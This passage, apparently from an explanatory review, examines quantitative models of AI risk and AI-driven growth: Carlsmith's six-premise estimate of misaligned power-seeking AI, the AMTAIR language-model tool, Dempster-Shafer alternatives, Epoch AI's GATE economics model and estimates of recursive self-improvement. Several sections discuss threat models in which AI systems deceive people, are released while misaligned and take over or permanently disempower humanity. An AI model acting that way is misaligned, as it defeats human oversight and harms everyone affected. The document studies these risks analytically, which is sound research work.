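E is the mean, and the covariance, cov, is positive when x and y tend to be high together. If the two 50 per cent premises depend on the same unknown fact, so that both are 10 per cent or both are 90 per cent, the product is either 1 or 81 per cent, with a mean of 41 per cent instead of 25. According to the article, the real covariances are probably not zero, but the Analytica model leaves them out. That omission matters more for estimating the mean than the exact shape of the distributions does.

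Drawing the probability of each premise independently also affects what the model shows about experts. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, asked several AI safety researchers to review Carlsmith's report and give their own numbers. Their median chance of catastrophe was 9.15 per cent. The modellers then fitted a distribution to the reviewers' answers on each premise and multiplied random draws from all six. In the resulting distribution, about one expert in ten would put the chance above 15 per cent, but half would put it below 1 per cent, far below the reviewers' own median. The independent draws are a probable cause. A reviewer who is pessimistic about one premise is often pessimistic about the others, but the simulation mixes one person's pessimism with another's optimism and produces views that perhaps nobody holds.

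The model also lets a user include the "outside view", an estimate based on comparable cases instead of the steps of the argument. Past predictions of human extinction have been wrong, and predictions about new technology have often exaggerated its effects. But humans displaced other species through intelligence, and machines might displace humans in the same way. The user turns such comparisons into a probability and decides how much weight to give it. If the premises give 5 per cent and the outside view gives 1 per cent, a simple weighted average is 4 per cent when the premises count three times as much, and 3 per cent when the two count equally. The model offers no way to find the correct weight, so the user has to make another judgement in addition to the six.

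### Do long chains make the risk look too small?

Multiplying probabilities makes long arguments look weak. Six premises at 80 per cent each give a combined probability of 26 per cent, and ten give 11 per cent. This is correct if the estimates are correct, since a story that needs ten things to happen is less likely than one that needs only the first two. But critics believe that people estimating the probabilities make predictable mistakes that make the result too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

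One mistake is to treat later premises as if the earlier ones might still be false, as in the example about hidden goals. Another is reluctance to give a probability near 100 per cent. Suppose someone would give a takeover a 40 per cent chance when considering it as a single step. If a modeller divides that step into three, the person's answers must average about 74 per cent for the combined probability to stay at 40 per cent. A cautious person who says 60 per cent each time ends up with 22 per cent, just over half the original estimate, despite having learned nothing new about AI.

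A chain of premises also describes only one route to catastrophe. If that route has a 5 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe and an independent route has the same chance, the chance that at least one does is 9.75 per cent. Adding premises usually makes the chain more specific, so it leaves out more routes.

Defenders of Carlsmith's method can point out that he conditions each premise on the earlier ones and is willing to assign high probabilities, such as 95 per cent for premise 6. A single overall guess can also be flawed, because people tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely. Someone who has just read a vivid account of an AI takeover may therefore give too high a probability.

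The MTAIR article suggests a shorter chain as a check. It merges premises 1 and 2 into one question about when AI of this kind will arrive, keeps the premise about the difficulty of alignment, and merges the last three into the chance of a takeover if the systems are misaligned. Carlsmith's own numbers again give 5.1 per cent (0.52 × 0.40 × 0.247). A real test would involve giving the short version to one group of experts and the long version to another. If the first group's risk estimates were much higher, the number of steps would be affecting the estimates.

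A deeper disagreement is about what happens by default. In Carlsmith's version, catastrophe occurs only if six things go wrong. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, thinks that several things must all go right for humanity to survive, including that someone builds a safe system and uses it in time to stop everyone else's dangerous ones. If each step is given a single probability, reversing the question doesn't change the result, as long as the probabilities are consistent. But if the probabilities are uncertain, the reversal puts the median risk above the mean rather than below it. For example, if survival requires two successes, and each has a chance of either 10 or 90 per cent, with both values equally likely, the median risk is 91 per cent and the mean is 75 per cent.

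Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, disagrees with Soares and thinks humanity could "muddle through" without a complete plan, as it has with earlier dangers. Which version is more accurate depends on facts about AI. A list of requirements for survival describes the situation well if alignment is very hard, many developers can each cause a catastrophe, and progress is too fast for governments to respond. If failures come slowly and people learn from them, a list of requirements for disaster is closer. Participants in the MTAIR workshop thought Carlsmith's version leaned towards optimism, but did not want to replace it with one that leaned equally far towards pessimism.

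### Networks from language models

Building a network by hand takes a long time. Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a master's thesis in philosophy and economics, presents AMTAIR, a program that uses language models to extract Bayesian networks from texts. The thesis describes five steps:

1. The program cleans up the text and finds the passages that contain arguments.
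2. A language model lists the claims and shows which ones influence which others, in an indented text format called ArgDown.
3. The program works out which probabilities the network needs and writes a question for each. A language model answers from the text, converting words such as "likely" into numbers where necessary. Meyer calls the result BayesDown.
4. The program checks the result for loops and inconsistent probabilities, then builds the network.
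5. It draws an interactive diagram in which users can open each claim and see its table.

Steps 2 and 3 are separate so that a person can correct the structure before any numbers go in.

Meyer first tried a textbook example with three variables: rain, a lawn sprinkler and wet grass. In the chapter on *AMTAIR*, the program finds the right arrows between them, but the printed results contain an error, apparently a swap of two figures. The chance of rain is 20 per cent, and the sprinkler runs 1 per cent of the time when it rains and 40 per cent of the time when it doesn't. The sprinkler's overall chance of running is therefore 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 32.2 per cent, but the results give that figure for wet grass and 44.8 per cent for the sprinkler.

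Carlsmith's report was a harder test. It suits the method because, as the chapter on *Context and Theoretical Foundations* notes, he states his premises separately and attaches a number to each. AMTAIR produced a network with 23 variables and 29 arrows, which required answers to more than 100 probability questions. Carlsmith's calculation has only six numbers, so a language model had to infer many of the others. One table covers the decision to release a system that may be misaligned:

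| Incentives to build APS systems | Does the AI deceive people? | Chance of release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Yes | 90% |
| Strong | No | 75% |
| Weak | Yes | 60% |
| Weak | No | 30% |

The order of these values is sensible, but a reader could easily mistake a language model's guess for Carlsmith's view. The network's probabilities are also inconsistent. Permanent disempowerment has a 20.8 per cent chance, and catastrophe is 95 per cent likely if disempowerment occurs and impossible otherwise. These values imply a 19.8 per cent chance of catastrophe, yet the network shows 5 per cent. The 20.8 per cent figure is the product of the probabilities of Carlsmith's first three premises, so the language model probably attached it to the wrong claim. One multiplication is enough to find the inconsistency, so AMTAIR's checks should have caught it.

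Meyer also illustrates how the network could assess a policy. In the example, mandatory safety certification lowers the chance that developers release a misaligned system from 70 per cent to between 10 and 20 per cent, and the risk of catastrophe falls from about 5 to about 1.2 per cent. The size of this fall depends almost entirely on the assumption that certification works 80 to 90 per cent of the time. In a simple chain, cutting any one factor by three-quarters cuts the final risk by three-quarters.

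To see how much human readers agree, Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer, who have experience in formal logic, independently extracted networks from a 2022 paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on near-term AI and existential risk. Their main variables and arrows matched almost perfectly, but some probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points. For example, a reasonable reader could assign anywhere from 40 to 70 per cent to the paper's claim that AI "may intensify cyber warfare". In a chain of three such links, the combined probability would range from 6 to 34 per cent. Each person needed four to six hours, whereas AMTAIR processed the same paper in under two minutes.

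This is decent evidence that the structure of an argument is easier to extract than its probabilities, though it rests on two people and one paper. It is much weaker evidence that AMTAIR's networks are accurate. Meyer reports that the program found the same main causal chain as human readers and that its probabilities fell within their range, but gives no scores and leaves full validation to future work. Meyer had also yet to run the adversarial tests listed in the thesis's *Discussion*, which use contradictory, circular and deceptive texts. The *Discussion* also gives an example of a likely failure. If a sentence states that alignment is possible but that economic pressure could prevent it, the program may record two separate claims and lose the connection between them.

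### Newer models and other measures of uncertainty

Later work has moved towards narrower risks with more evidence available. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* presents nine probabilistic models of cyber attacks in which the attackers use AI. Its precedent is in nuclear safety, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic study of reactor accidents to use probabilities in 1975. Cyber attacks are common enough for researchers to collect statistics on them, so these models have a better basis than Carlsmith's estimates did.

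A critic asked whether it would be more accurate to ask cybersecurity experts directly for the total risk. Jakub Krys replied that experts at the project's workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about and that their answers were easier to combine. He conceded that passing those answers through the model might introduce errors that cancel the benefit. The modellers also argued that, regardless of accuracy, an explicit network shows which factors contribute most to the total and where experts disagree, which a single overall estimate does not.

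In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Andrew Lohn (2026) doubts that probability is the right measure for AI catastrophe, because it works well for randomness, such as the roll of a die, but the main problem with AI is ignorance. Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so what he calls the Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. As many as four sides could have one, so the Plausibility is 4/6. The difference between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance.

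Lohn recommends expressing AI risk as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. An expert who says there is a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe might mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, or might mean 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. In both cases the evidence for catastrophe is a third as strong as the evidence against it, but in the second there is hardly any evidence. A Bayesian network with ordinary probabilities would treat the two answers the same way.

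The MTAIR team had considered this approach, known as Dempster–Shafer theory, but expected to use distributions over probabilities because these were simpler and the model had to support decisions. Lohn's numbers show more clearly how much evidence is missing, but they are harder to act on. In the second answer, the Belief is 0.1 per cent and the Plausibility is 99.7 per cent, so an official who must decide now whether to pay for a safety measure still needs some way to choose a figure in between.

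## How do models link compute to automation and growth?

The small map used one invented number to set how much automation each rise in compute would bring. Epoch AI's GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) uses a chain of equations instead. Investors pay for chips and research, which produce effective compute. This lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more chips and research.

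GATE builds on Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. Davidson's central assumption was that AI systems trained with more compute can do a larger share of the tasks in the economy. According to Epoch AI, his median estimate of the compute needed to train AGI was 10³⁶ FLOP, and he introduced the "FLOP gap", the difference in compute between AI that begins to affect the economy and AI that can do everything. Epoch AI keeps both ideas and adds them to a standard model of economic growth, in which investment depends on its future returns.

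### From money to effective compute

GATE's first module turns spending into effective compute. Hardware efficiency, H, is the number of FLOP that one dollar of chips can perform in a year. Software efficiency, S, is the number of effective FLOP that each physical FLOP is worth, and it starts at 1. Both improve with spending on research and development (R&D), written here as R:

- Growth rate of H = θ₁ × H^(−φ₁) × R₁^λ₁
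- Growth rate of S = θ₂ × S^(−φ₂) × R₂^λ₂

The exponent λ sets how strongly progress responds to spending, and φ sets how much harder progress becomes as the technology improves. The constant θ scales the result to match recent progress, which Epoch AI puts at 27.5 per cent a year for hardware and 70 per cent for software.

With the default λ of 0.14, doubling the hardware R&D budget speeds up progress by only a tenth, from 27.5 to 30.3 per cent a year. The φ exponents are 0.077 for hardware and 0.32 for software, so each doubling of efficiency slows further progress by 5 per cent in hardware and 20 per cent in software. To keep the same pace after each doubling, a society has to increase hardware R&D spending by about half and software R&D spending almost fivefold. The evidence behind these exponents is thin. Epoch AI bases λ loosely on a study of Stockfish, a chess program, because researchers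 had by far the best data on it.

Neither technology can improve for ever, so Epoch AI multiplies each growth rate by a factor that falls from 1 to 0 as efficiency approaches a ceiling:

(log maximum − log current level) / (log maximum − log starting level)

The default ceiling on hardware efficiency is 100,000 times its starting level. When efficiency reaches about 316 times its starting level, which is halfway to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale, it grows at half the rate it would without a ceiling.

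Better software improves every chip already in use, whereas better hardware improves only the chips that people buy afterwards. Effective compute, C, therefore changes as follows:

Change in C = C × (growth rate of S) − 0.3 × C + (new chips) × H × S

The middle term is depreciation. GPUs, the chips used for AI, lasted an average of 2.8 years in one large supercomputer, so Epoch AI assumes that about 30 per cent of the stock is lost each year. At the starting rate of software progress, effective compute would at first grow by about 40 per cent a year even if nobody bought another chip.

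Buying chips quickly is expensive because manufacturers need time to expand. A chip factory usually takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to begin production. In GATE, the cost of expansion depends on x, the year's purchases as a share of existing capacity:

Cost relative to the normal price = ((1 + 2x)⁴ − 1) / 8x

In GATE, adding a tenth to the world's stock of compute costs about a third more than the normal price. Adding half costs 3.75 times the normal price, and doubling the stock costs ten times. Epoch AI assumed the fourth power in this cost formula because chip production seems harder to expand than ordinary industry, for which GATE uses a squared term.

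Epoch AI also caps usable compute at 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year because chips give off heat. Running that much compute would take energy equal to about 1 per cent of what the Earth radiates. The cap has no practical effect in the early years of a simulation.

### Dividing compute between training and inference

Once the compute exists, someone has to divide it between training and inference. Epoch AI expresses the exchange between the two as:

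Capability = (largest training run) × ι^(1/m)

Here ι (iota) is the factor by which inference compute increases, and m is the number of tenfold increases in inference compute that can replace one tenfold increase in training compute. By default, ι is at most 100,000 and m is 2, so extra inference can make a model as capable as one with about 316 times more training compute. The largest training run at the start of the simulation, which uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, can then be equivalent to one that uses 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

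In GATE, AI needs more inference compute to do harder tasks. The model places all work tasks on a scale from 0, the easiest for AI, to 1, the hardest. A "digital worker" is enough inference compute to do as much of a task as one person would. If the largest training run is big enough for the task, a digital worker takes 10¹⁵ FLOP a year for the easiest task and 10²⁴ for the hardest. Epoch AI based the lower figure on early programs for reading printed characters and the upper one on estimates of the computation in a human brain.

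If the training run is ten times too small for a task, AI needs 10^m times as much inference compute to do it, or 100 times as much by default (m = 2). If the training run is more than 316 times too small, AI cannot do the task at all.

Epoch AI estimates that about 10²⁸ FLOP a year were available for running AI at the start of 2025. That would support ten trillion digital workers on the easiest task but only 10,000 on the hardest, even with a large enough training run. If the training run were ten times too small, it would support only 100 on the hardest task. An economy might therefore have AI that can do every job but too little compute to use it widely.

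The assumption that bigger training runs make hard tasks cheaper may be wrong. Developers usually charge more per word for their largest models, so a larger model saves money only if it finishes the job in fewer words or attempts. Testing would be needed to show whether larger models do this consistently enough to justify using one exponent for all tasks.

### The automation function and the FLOP gap

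GATE's second module converts capability into the share of tasks that AI can do. It has three parameters. T is the effective compute needed to automate every task. The FLOP gap, g, is the number of tenfold increases in compute (orders of magnitude) between the point where automation starts to rise and T. The third, f₀, is the share of tasks already automated at the start. Between the two points, the share for capability C is:

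f(C) = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ T + g) / g

The share of tasks automated stays at f₀ when compute is below T / 10^g and is 100 per cent when compute is above T. Between those two points, as in the small map, every tenfold increase in compute automates the same additional share of tasks.

As an example with invented values, suppose T is 10³⁶, the gap is six orders of magnitude and f₀ is 10 per cent. Automation then starts to rise at an effective compute of 10³⁰. At 10³³, halfway through the gap, AI can do 0.10 + 0.90 × (33 − 36 + 6) / 6 = 55 per cent of tasks.

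With a gap of four, automation does not start to rise until 10³². At 10³³ AI is only a quarter of the way through the gap, and the automated share is 0.10 + 0.90 × 1/4 = 32.5 per cent. The table also includes a case with a higher T:

| Effective compute | T = 10³⁶, gap of 6 | T = 10³⁶, gap of 4 | T = 10³⁸, gap of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10³¹ | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| 10³² | 40% | 10% | 10% |
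| 10³³ | 55% | 32.5% | 25% |
| 10³⁴ | 70% | 55% | 40% |
| 10³⁵ | 85% | 77.5% | 55% |
| 10³⁶ | 100% | 100% | 70% |

A smaller gap delays automation and then makes it faster. Each tenfold increase in compute automates 22.5 per cent of tasks if the gap is four orders of magnitude, and 15 per cent if it is six. If compute grows by five orders of magnitude a decade, which Epoch AI treats as the current trend, going from 10 to 100 per cent automation takes eight years with the smaller gap and 12 with the larger one. A government would therefore have less time to react if the gap were smaller.

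The last two columns are identical up to 10³², with AI staying at 10 per cent of tasks, so observations up to that point could not show which of the two curves the economy was on. At 10³⁶, the first gives full automation, while the second leaves 30 per cent of tasks to people.

Epoch AI's default for T is about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP. The figure comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the compute needed for transformative AI from biological comparisons, such as the human brain and evolution. Users can choose any value from 10³³ to 10⁴¹.

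GATE sets the gap as a fraction of the distance between the largest training run at the start and T. The default fraction, 0.55, gives a gap of about six orders of magnitude. Epoch AI admits the evidence for this fraction is weak. It reasons that several studies forecast substantial automation within a decade, and that ten years of growth at the current rate would bring the largest run to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, six orders of magnitude below T.

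The starting share of 10 per cent is based on two rough estimates. Spending on computing has reached about 0.1 per cent of world output, which corresponds to 10 per cent automation in GATE's equations. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that automation changed the content of American work by about 10 per cent between 1987 and 2017.

The paper's tables and text give different values for several defaults, so reproducing the results takes some care. The gap fraction appears as both 0.55 and 0.52, and the ceiling on software efficiency as both 10,000 and 100,000.

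### From automated tasks to output

The third module is close to a textbook model of economic growth. With the default parameters, output is:

Y = A × L^0.65 × K^0.35

K is physical capital, such as buildings and machines. L combines the work of people and digital workers across all tasks, and tasks that only people can do limit L. A is the general level of technology, which Epoch AI keeps constant, so AI improves chips and algorithms but no other technology. Users can also add a fixed resource, such as land.

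In most growth models, investment can increase capital (K) but not labour (L). Doubling K alone raises output by only 27 per cent, and each further doubling leaves fewer people to operate each machine. Doubling both K and L doubles output. Once AI can do most tasks, investors can buy labour in the form of chips, so the supply of workers limits growth less. Being able to buy labour this way accounts for nearly all of the growth in GATE.

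### The social planner

Someone in the model has to decide how much to invest. Epoch AI gives the job to a "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker who controls the whole world economy and wants to make people as well off as possible over time. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware R&D and software R&D, and divides compute between training and inference. The planner's goal is to maximise:

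V = Σ e^(−(β − n)t) × u(c), where u(c) = (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η)

Here c is consumption per person in year t, and n is population growth. The discount rate β, 5 per cent by default, makes later consumption count for less. The parameter η, 1.45 by default, makes an extra dollar worth less to a rich person than to a poor one. At this default, when someone's consumption doubles, the value of a further dollar falls by almost two-thirds.

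Because no formula gives the best plan directly, the computer starts with a guess and repeatedly adjusts it in whatever direction raises V. A plan has five free choices in each of 160 years, so the computer adjusts 800 numbers at once. It can settle on a plan that isn't the best. To check for this, Epoch AI also solves a simpler version of the problem and confirms that the simple plan does not beat the full one. Epoch AI's documentation advises users who see a strange result to change the parameters slightly, because a large jump in the result may be an optimisation error.

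Unlike real firms, the planner knows in advance how much compute full automation requires and receives all the benefits of automation. A company that pays for a better algorithm may see its rivals copy it within months. Firms also duplicate each other's training runs, hold back products for strategic reasons and have to raise money from investors who may doubt them. In economic theory, perfectly competitive markets can reach the same result as a planner, but only if nobody's decisions help or harm others without compensation, which is far from true of AI research.

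GATE's results therefore describe what would be best for an average household if the model were correct, rather than predict what firms will do. The planner judges what is best only by consumption. The calculation leaves out accidents, wars and loss of human control, so the planner has no reason to slow down for safety. The model also has no markets, so it has no wages, prices or interest rates to compare with real ones.

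### What the default run shows

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the planner's optimal investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion. This is 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners announced for Stargate, their project to build AI data centres. Epoch AI's launch announcement for GATE gives a figure of nearly $20 trillion a year, or 20 per cent of world output, and calls it unrealistic. It also reports that investment in compute alone may exceed 10 per cent of world output, about 50 times the level at the time.

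A rough calculation shows why the planner spends so much. Potlogea and Ho put the world's total pay for labour at about $50 trillion a year. Suppose AI will be able to do all of that work in ten years, and extra spending now would make that happen a year sooner. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, $50 trillion in ten years is worth about $31 trillion today, more than the planner's entire $25 trillion. The gain is worth less today if people will be richer by then. If consumption per person grows by 10 per cent a year, η raises the effective discount rate to about 19.5 per cent, and the gain is worth only about $8 trillion.

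Epoch AI finds that AI raises economic growth to between two and 20 times its recent average of 3 per cent a year, or 6 to 60 per cent. Potlogea and Ho found that growth may exceed 20 per cent a year once AI can do 30 per cent of tasks. "Explosive growth", which they define as more than 30 per cent a year, requires AI that can do about 50 to 70 per cent of tasks.

The most quoted result is 23 per cent growth in the world economy in 2027. Potlogea and Ho confirm that this is the default prediction but consider it extremely unlikely. At that rate the economy would double in a little over three years, compared with 23 years at 3 per cent.

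The default values may explain why growth comes so early. With a T of 3 × 10³⁶ and a gap of about six orders of magnitude, automation starts to rise at a capability of roughly 3.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The largest training run at the start is far below that, but the planner controls all 10²⁸ FLOP a year of available compute and could put it into one run. Extra inference would multiply that run's capability by 316, to 3.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The planner could therefore come very close to the point where automation starts to rise in a single year, before buying any new chips. In reality, many companies own that compute, and most of it is busy with other work.

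A similar calculation makes full automation look closer than the size of T suggests. If inference supplies a factor of 316 and software reaches its lower default ceiling of 10,000, the physical training run needs only about 10³⁰ FLOP. Today's chips could perform that in a year for about $1 trillion at normal prices. However, GATE doesn't limit training runs by the time chips need to exchange data, which research cited by Epoch AI found could severely limit runs somewhere between 10²⁸ and 10³¹ FLOP.

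### Less confident investors

Epoch AI built three optional add-ons for real-world features that might slow things down. One stops people from changing jobs when AI takes over their tasks. The other two change how the planner invests.

The R&D add-on models spillovers, the benefits of research that go to people who did not pay for it. The planner chooses a plan believing that R&D is less productive than it is, and the simulation then runs that plan with the true values. Potlogea and Ho divided the apparent effect of R&D spending by ten. Because λ is 0.14, this lowers the progress the planner expects from a given budget by only 28 per cent. Investment in 2025 barely changed. This is not very surprising, since the add-on makes research look less attractive but does not change the return on chips.

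With the uncertainty add-on, the planner no longer knows whether full automation is possible. It weighs several possible automation curves, which are identical at first but level off at different shares of tasks. In an invented example, the planner gives a 50 per cent chance to a curve that stops at 30 per cent of tasks, 20 per cent to one that stops at 60 per cent, and 30 per cent to one that reaches 100 per cent. Once AI has automated more than 30 per cent of tasks, the planner can rule out the first curve. The chance of full automation then rises from 30 per cent to 0.3 / 0.5 = 60 per cent, which makes investment more attractive.

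Potlogea and Ho assume that automation is equally likely to stop at 30 per cent of tasks or to reach all of them. Together with the R&D add-on, this assumption cuts initial investment in AI from 24 to about 15 per cent of world output. With the job-switching add-on as well, the economy grows by 12 per cent a year when AI can do 40 per cent of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their twentieth-century peak. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

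This is less reassuring than it looks, because the planner's doubts are always wrong. Epoch AI requires the true curve to reach 100 per cent, so the add-on can show the effects of investors worrying that AI will stall, but not the effects of an actual stall. If the limit really were 30 per cent, as Potlogea and Ho's planner fears, much of the investment would have been wasted and the final burst of growth would never come.

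### The economists' objections

The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discussed GATE in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), an episode of their podcast. Both put the chance of growth above 20 per cent in 2027 at about one in a thousand, before and after reading the paper. Benzell argued that even if AI that could do all non-physical work appeared immediately, two years would be too short to build the robots for everything else. As a rough guess, only a quarter of work could be done remotely, and AI would have to take over all of it to approach such growth. GATE has no separate stage for building robots, so in the model a digital worker needs only compute to drive a lorry or mine ore.

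Benzell and Fradkin also tried the model's online version. When they lowered the gap fraction from 55 to 40 per cent, the surge in growth moved from 2027 to 2028, as expected with a smaller gap. Fradkin was suspicious that a parameter nobody has a clue about could shift the results so easily. But a one-year delay is modest, and a bigger problem is that no permitted setting prevents the surge. Benzell entered the most pessimistic values he could and still got 10 per cent growth in 2030. He thought such a model should allow for a future without a takeoff, even if its makers think a takeoff is likely.

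Some objections are easier to answer. Benzell said he had no idea where the 10 per cent starting share came from, but the paper's appendix gives its two sources. The pair also described the automation curve as a sigmoid, an S-shape with gentle bends, but the published function has a straight section between two sharp corners. Their complaint that Epoch AI had little basis for the curve's shape applies either way.

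Benzell objected mainly to the planner. He would have let users set the saving rate, as in the small map, where firms always invest a tenth of output. The planner's saving depends on β and η, whose effects are hard to follow, and on a single household that represents everyone. But full automation would shift the two-thirds of income that workers now receive to the owners of capital, who may save more or less than workers do. Governments can also change national saving by running deficits. A fixed rate would ignore the effect that expectations about AI clearly have on investment, but users could at least see what they had assumed.

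He also pointed out that the planner never trains the same model twice, while real companies do. If five leading developers split the world's training compute equally, the largest run would be a fifth as large as in GATE, or 0.7 orders of magnitude smaller. With a gap of six orders of magnitude, that lowers the automated share by about 10 percentage points, or delays a given level of automation by a little over a year at the current trend. Competition between developers may therefore matter more through its effect on how much they spend than through this duplication. Fradkin guessed that firms would invest too little because so much of the benefit goes to others.

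Some of GATE's omissions lower its growth estimates. Benzell and Fradkin noted that general technology does not improve in the model, so an AI that can run a factory never finds a more efficient way to heat it. Epoch AI acknowledges this omission and several others, including the lack of competing firms and the fixed relationship between human and AI work. That relationship may change as AI improves. A system that helps an experienced lawyer today might replace the lawyer later, and one constant parameter cannot describe both stages.

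Benzell and Fradkin still found GATE useful because it puts the technologists' assumptions in a form that economists can debate. They did not consider it a practical tool for prediction or planning.

### Epoch AI's reply

Potlogea and Ho published their article about three months after the model, partly to answer such critics. They agree that the default growth rates are far too high and that GATE leaves out the time new technology takes to spread. They also say they cannot explain why the planner's investment differs from real investment. Besides spillovers and uncertainty, they suggest that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits, or may find it hard to imagine such a large change. Investors may also know something important that the model gets wrong.

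Potlogea and Ho point out that criticism comes from both directions. Some AI researchers think GATE is too cautious because it does not allow AI to improve its own software very quickly without a matching expansion of the economy. They conclude that extreme confidence is a mistake on either side, such as giving explosive growth this century less than a 1 per cent chance or more than a 99 per cent chance. They also think the world is probably investing too little in AI, but say one must weigh this against the harm AI could do to others.

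The first conclusion is reasonable but does not need GATE, since few people could justify 99 per cent confidence about the economy in 2100. The stronger claim is that the results should puzzle sceptics, because growth accelerates in most of the simulations, even with all the add-ons. Every run assumes that compute eventually automates every task. Given that assumption, the simulations show that certain frictions are too weak to prevent explosive growth, but a sceptic who doubts it learns little from them. The investment result is even weaker evidence, because optimal spending in the model is 50 times more than anyone has chosen, and GATE cannot show whether the enormous mistake lies with investors or in the model.

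When it released GATE in March 2025, Epoch AI promised regular updates and a more detailed study of the results. It does not appear to have published a revised version, and the online documentation mentions none. In its report on the previous year's work, Epoch AI (2026) still describes fitting the model to real data and adjusting its equations to give realistic predictions as further work. It also states that the modelled economy reinvests over a fifth of its output in AI even under uncertainty. That is hard to reconcile with the 15 per cent that Potlogea and Ho found, unless it refers to a later year or to different settings. In the documentation, Epoch AI warns that the model's numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns and are not its own forecasts.

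## Where does labour enter the model?

Labour has three roles in a transition model. Researchers' work improves AI, AI takes over tasks that people do now, and jobs and wages are among the outcomes. GATE greatly simplifies all three. Its research depends on money rather than on who does the work, its workers can change jobs either freely or not at all, and it leaves out wages.

### When AI does the research

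In GATE, software efficiency (S) improves faster when spending on research (R) is higher, and more slowly as good ideas get harder to find:

Growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ

Now let R stand for the amount of research instead of its cost, and suppose that AI systems do all of it on a fixed stock of chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many digital researchers. R is then k × S, where k depends on the number of chips, and the equation becomes:

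Growth rate of S = θ × k^λ × S^(λ − φ)

If λ is larger than φ, the growth rate rises as software improves, even without more people or chips. If the two are equal, the growth rate stays constant. If λ is smaller, every improvement still produces more research, but ideas get harder to find so quickly that the growth rate falls.

Epoch AI calculated GATE's default λ of 0.14 by multiplying 0.4, which is how strongly progress responds to researchers' labour, by 0.35, which converts spending into labour. When AI supplies the labour directly, 0.4 is the better value for λ. Because 0.4 is larger than GATE's default φ of 0.32, each doubling of software efficiency then speeds up progress by about 6 per cent. With the default λ, each doubling slows progress by 12 per cent.

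Even so, the acceleration is slight. Starting from GATE's 70 per cent a year, the first doubling would take just under a year and the tenth about seven months. GATE's ceiling on software efficiency would cancel even this acceleration. If the ceiling is 10,000 times the starting level, the first doubling covers 7.5 per cent of the distance to it on a logarithmic scale. That slows progress by more than the extra research speeds it up.

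### How strong is the loop now?

Economists at several universities and at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, have estimated the strength of this loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). They look for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up even if the number of researchers, training compute and all other outside inputs stay fixed. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people apply it to any technology that helps to improve itself and others only to one that does so without human help.

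Their loop has one more step than the equation above. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. Progress accelerates if:

(λ / φ) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithms) > 1

In the simpler version, doubling software efficiency doubles research effort, so the last two terms multiply to 1 and the condition is again that λ exceeds φ.

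Cunningham and colleagues estimate λ / φ from history. If progress has been steady, research effort must have grown just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The ratio then equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a ratio of 1.

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability by combining many test results into one score. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort, so each point would have to raise it by roughly 15 per cent.

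The actual gain per point seems to be lower than the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required an almost twelvefold gain.

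Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported a gain of between 1.4 and 2 times, or only 2 to 4 per cent per point. Faster engineering also raises total research effort by less than it raises engineers' output, because research needs compute for experiments too.

But two other numbers could reverse the conclusion. The 9 per cent is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the return has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the recent return would be about 17 per cent per point, and AI would already have crossed the threshold. They also cite a 2026 estimate that algorithms improve tenfold each year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples each year, that would raise λ / φ to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent. On the other hand, research effort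 may now be growing by much more than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

The estimate therefore gives little reason to be confident on either side. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's writers call it "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. AI companies could narrow the uncertainty by publishing what they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI for research, along with measurements of how much each new model speeds up their work.

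### What could stop the acceleration?

Even if AI did all of the research, an "intelligence explosion" might not follow. In the equations, ideas could get harder to find too quickly, or research could run short of something it needs. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an explosion would unquestionably follow from a machine more intelligent than people, because it could design still better machines.

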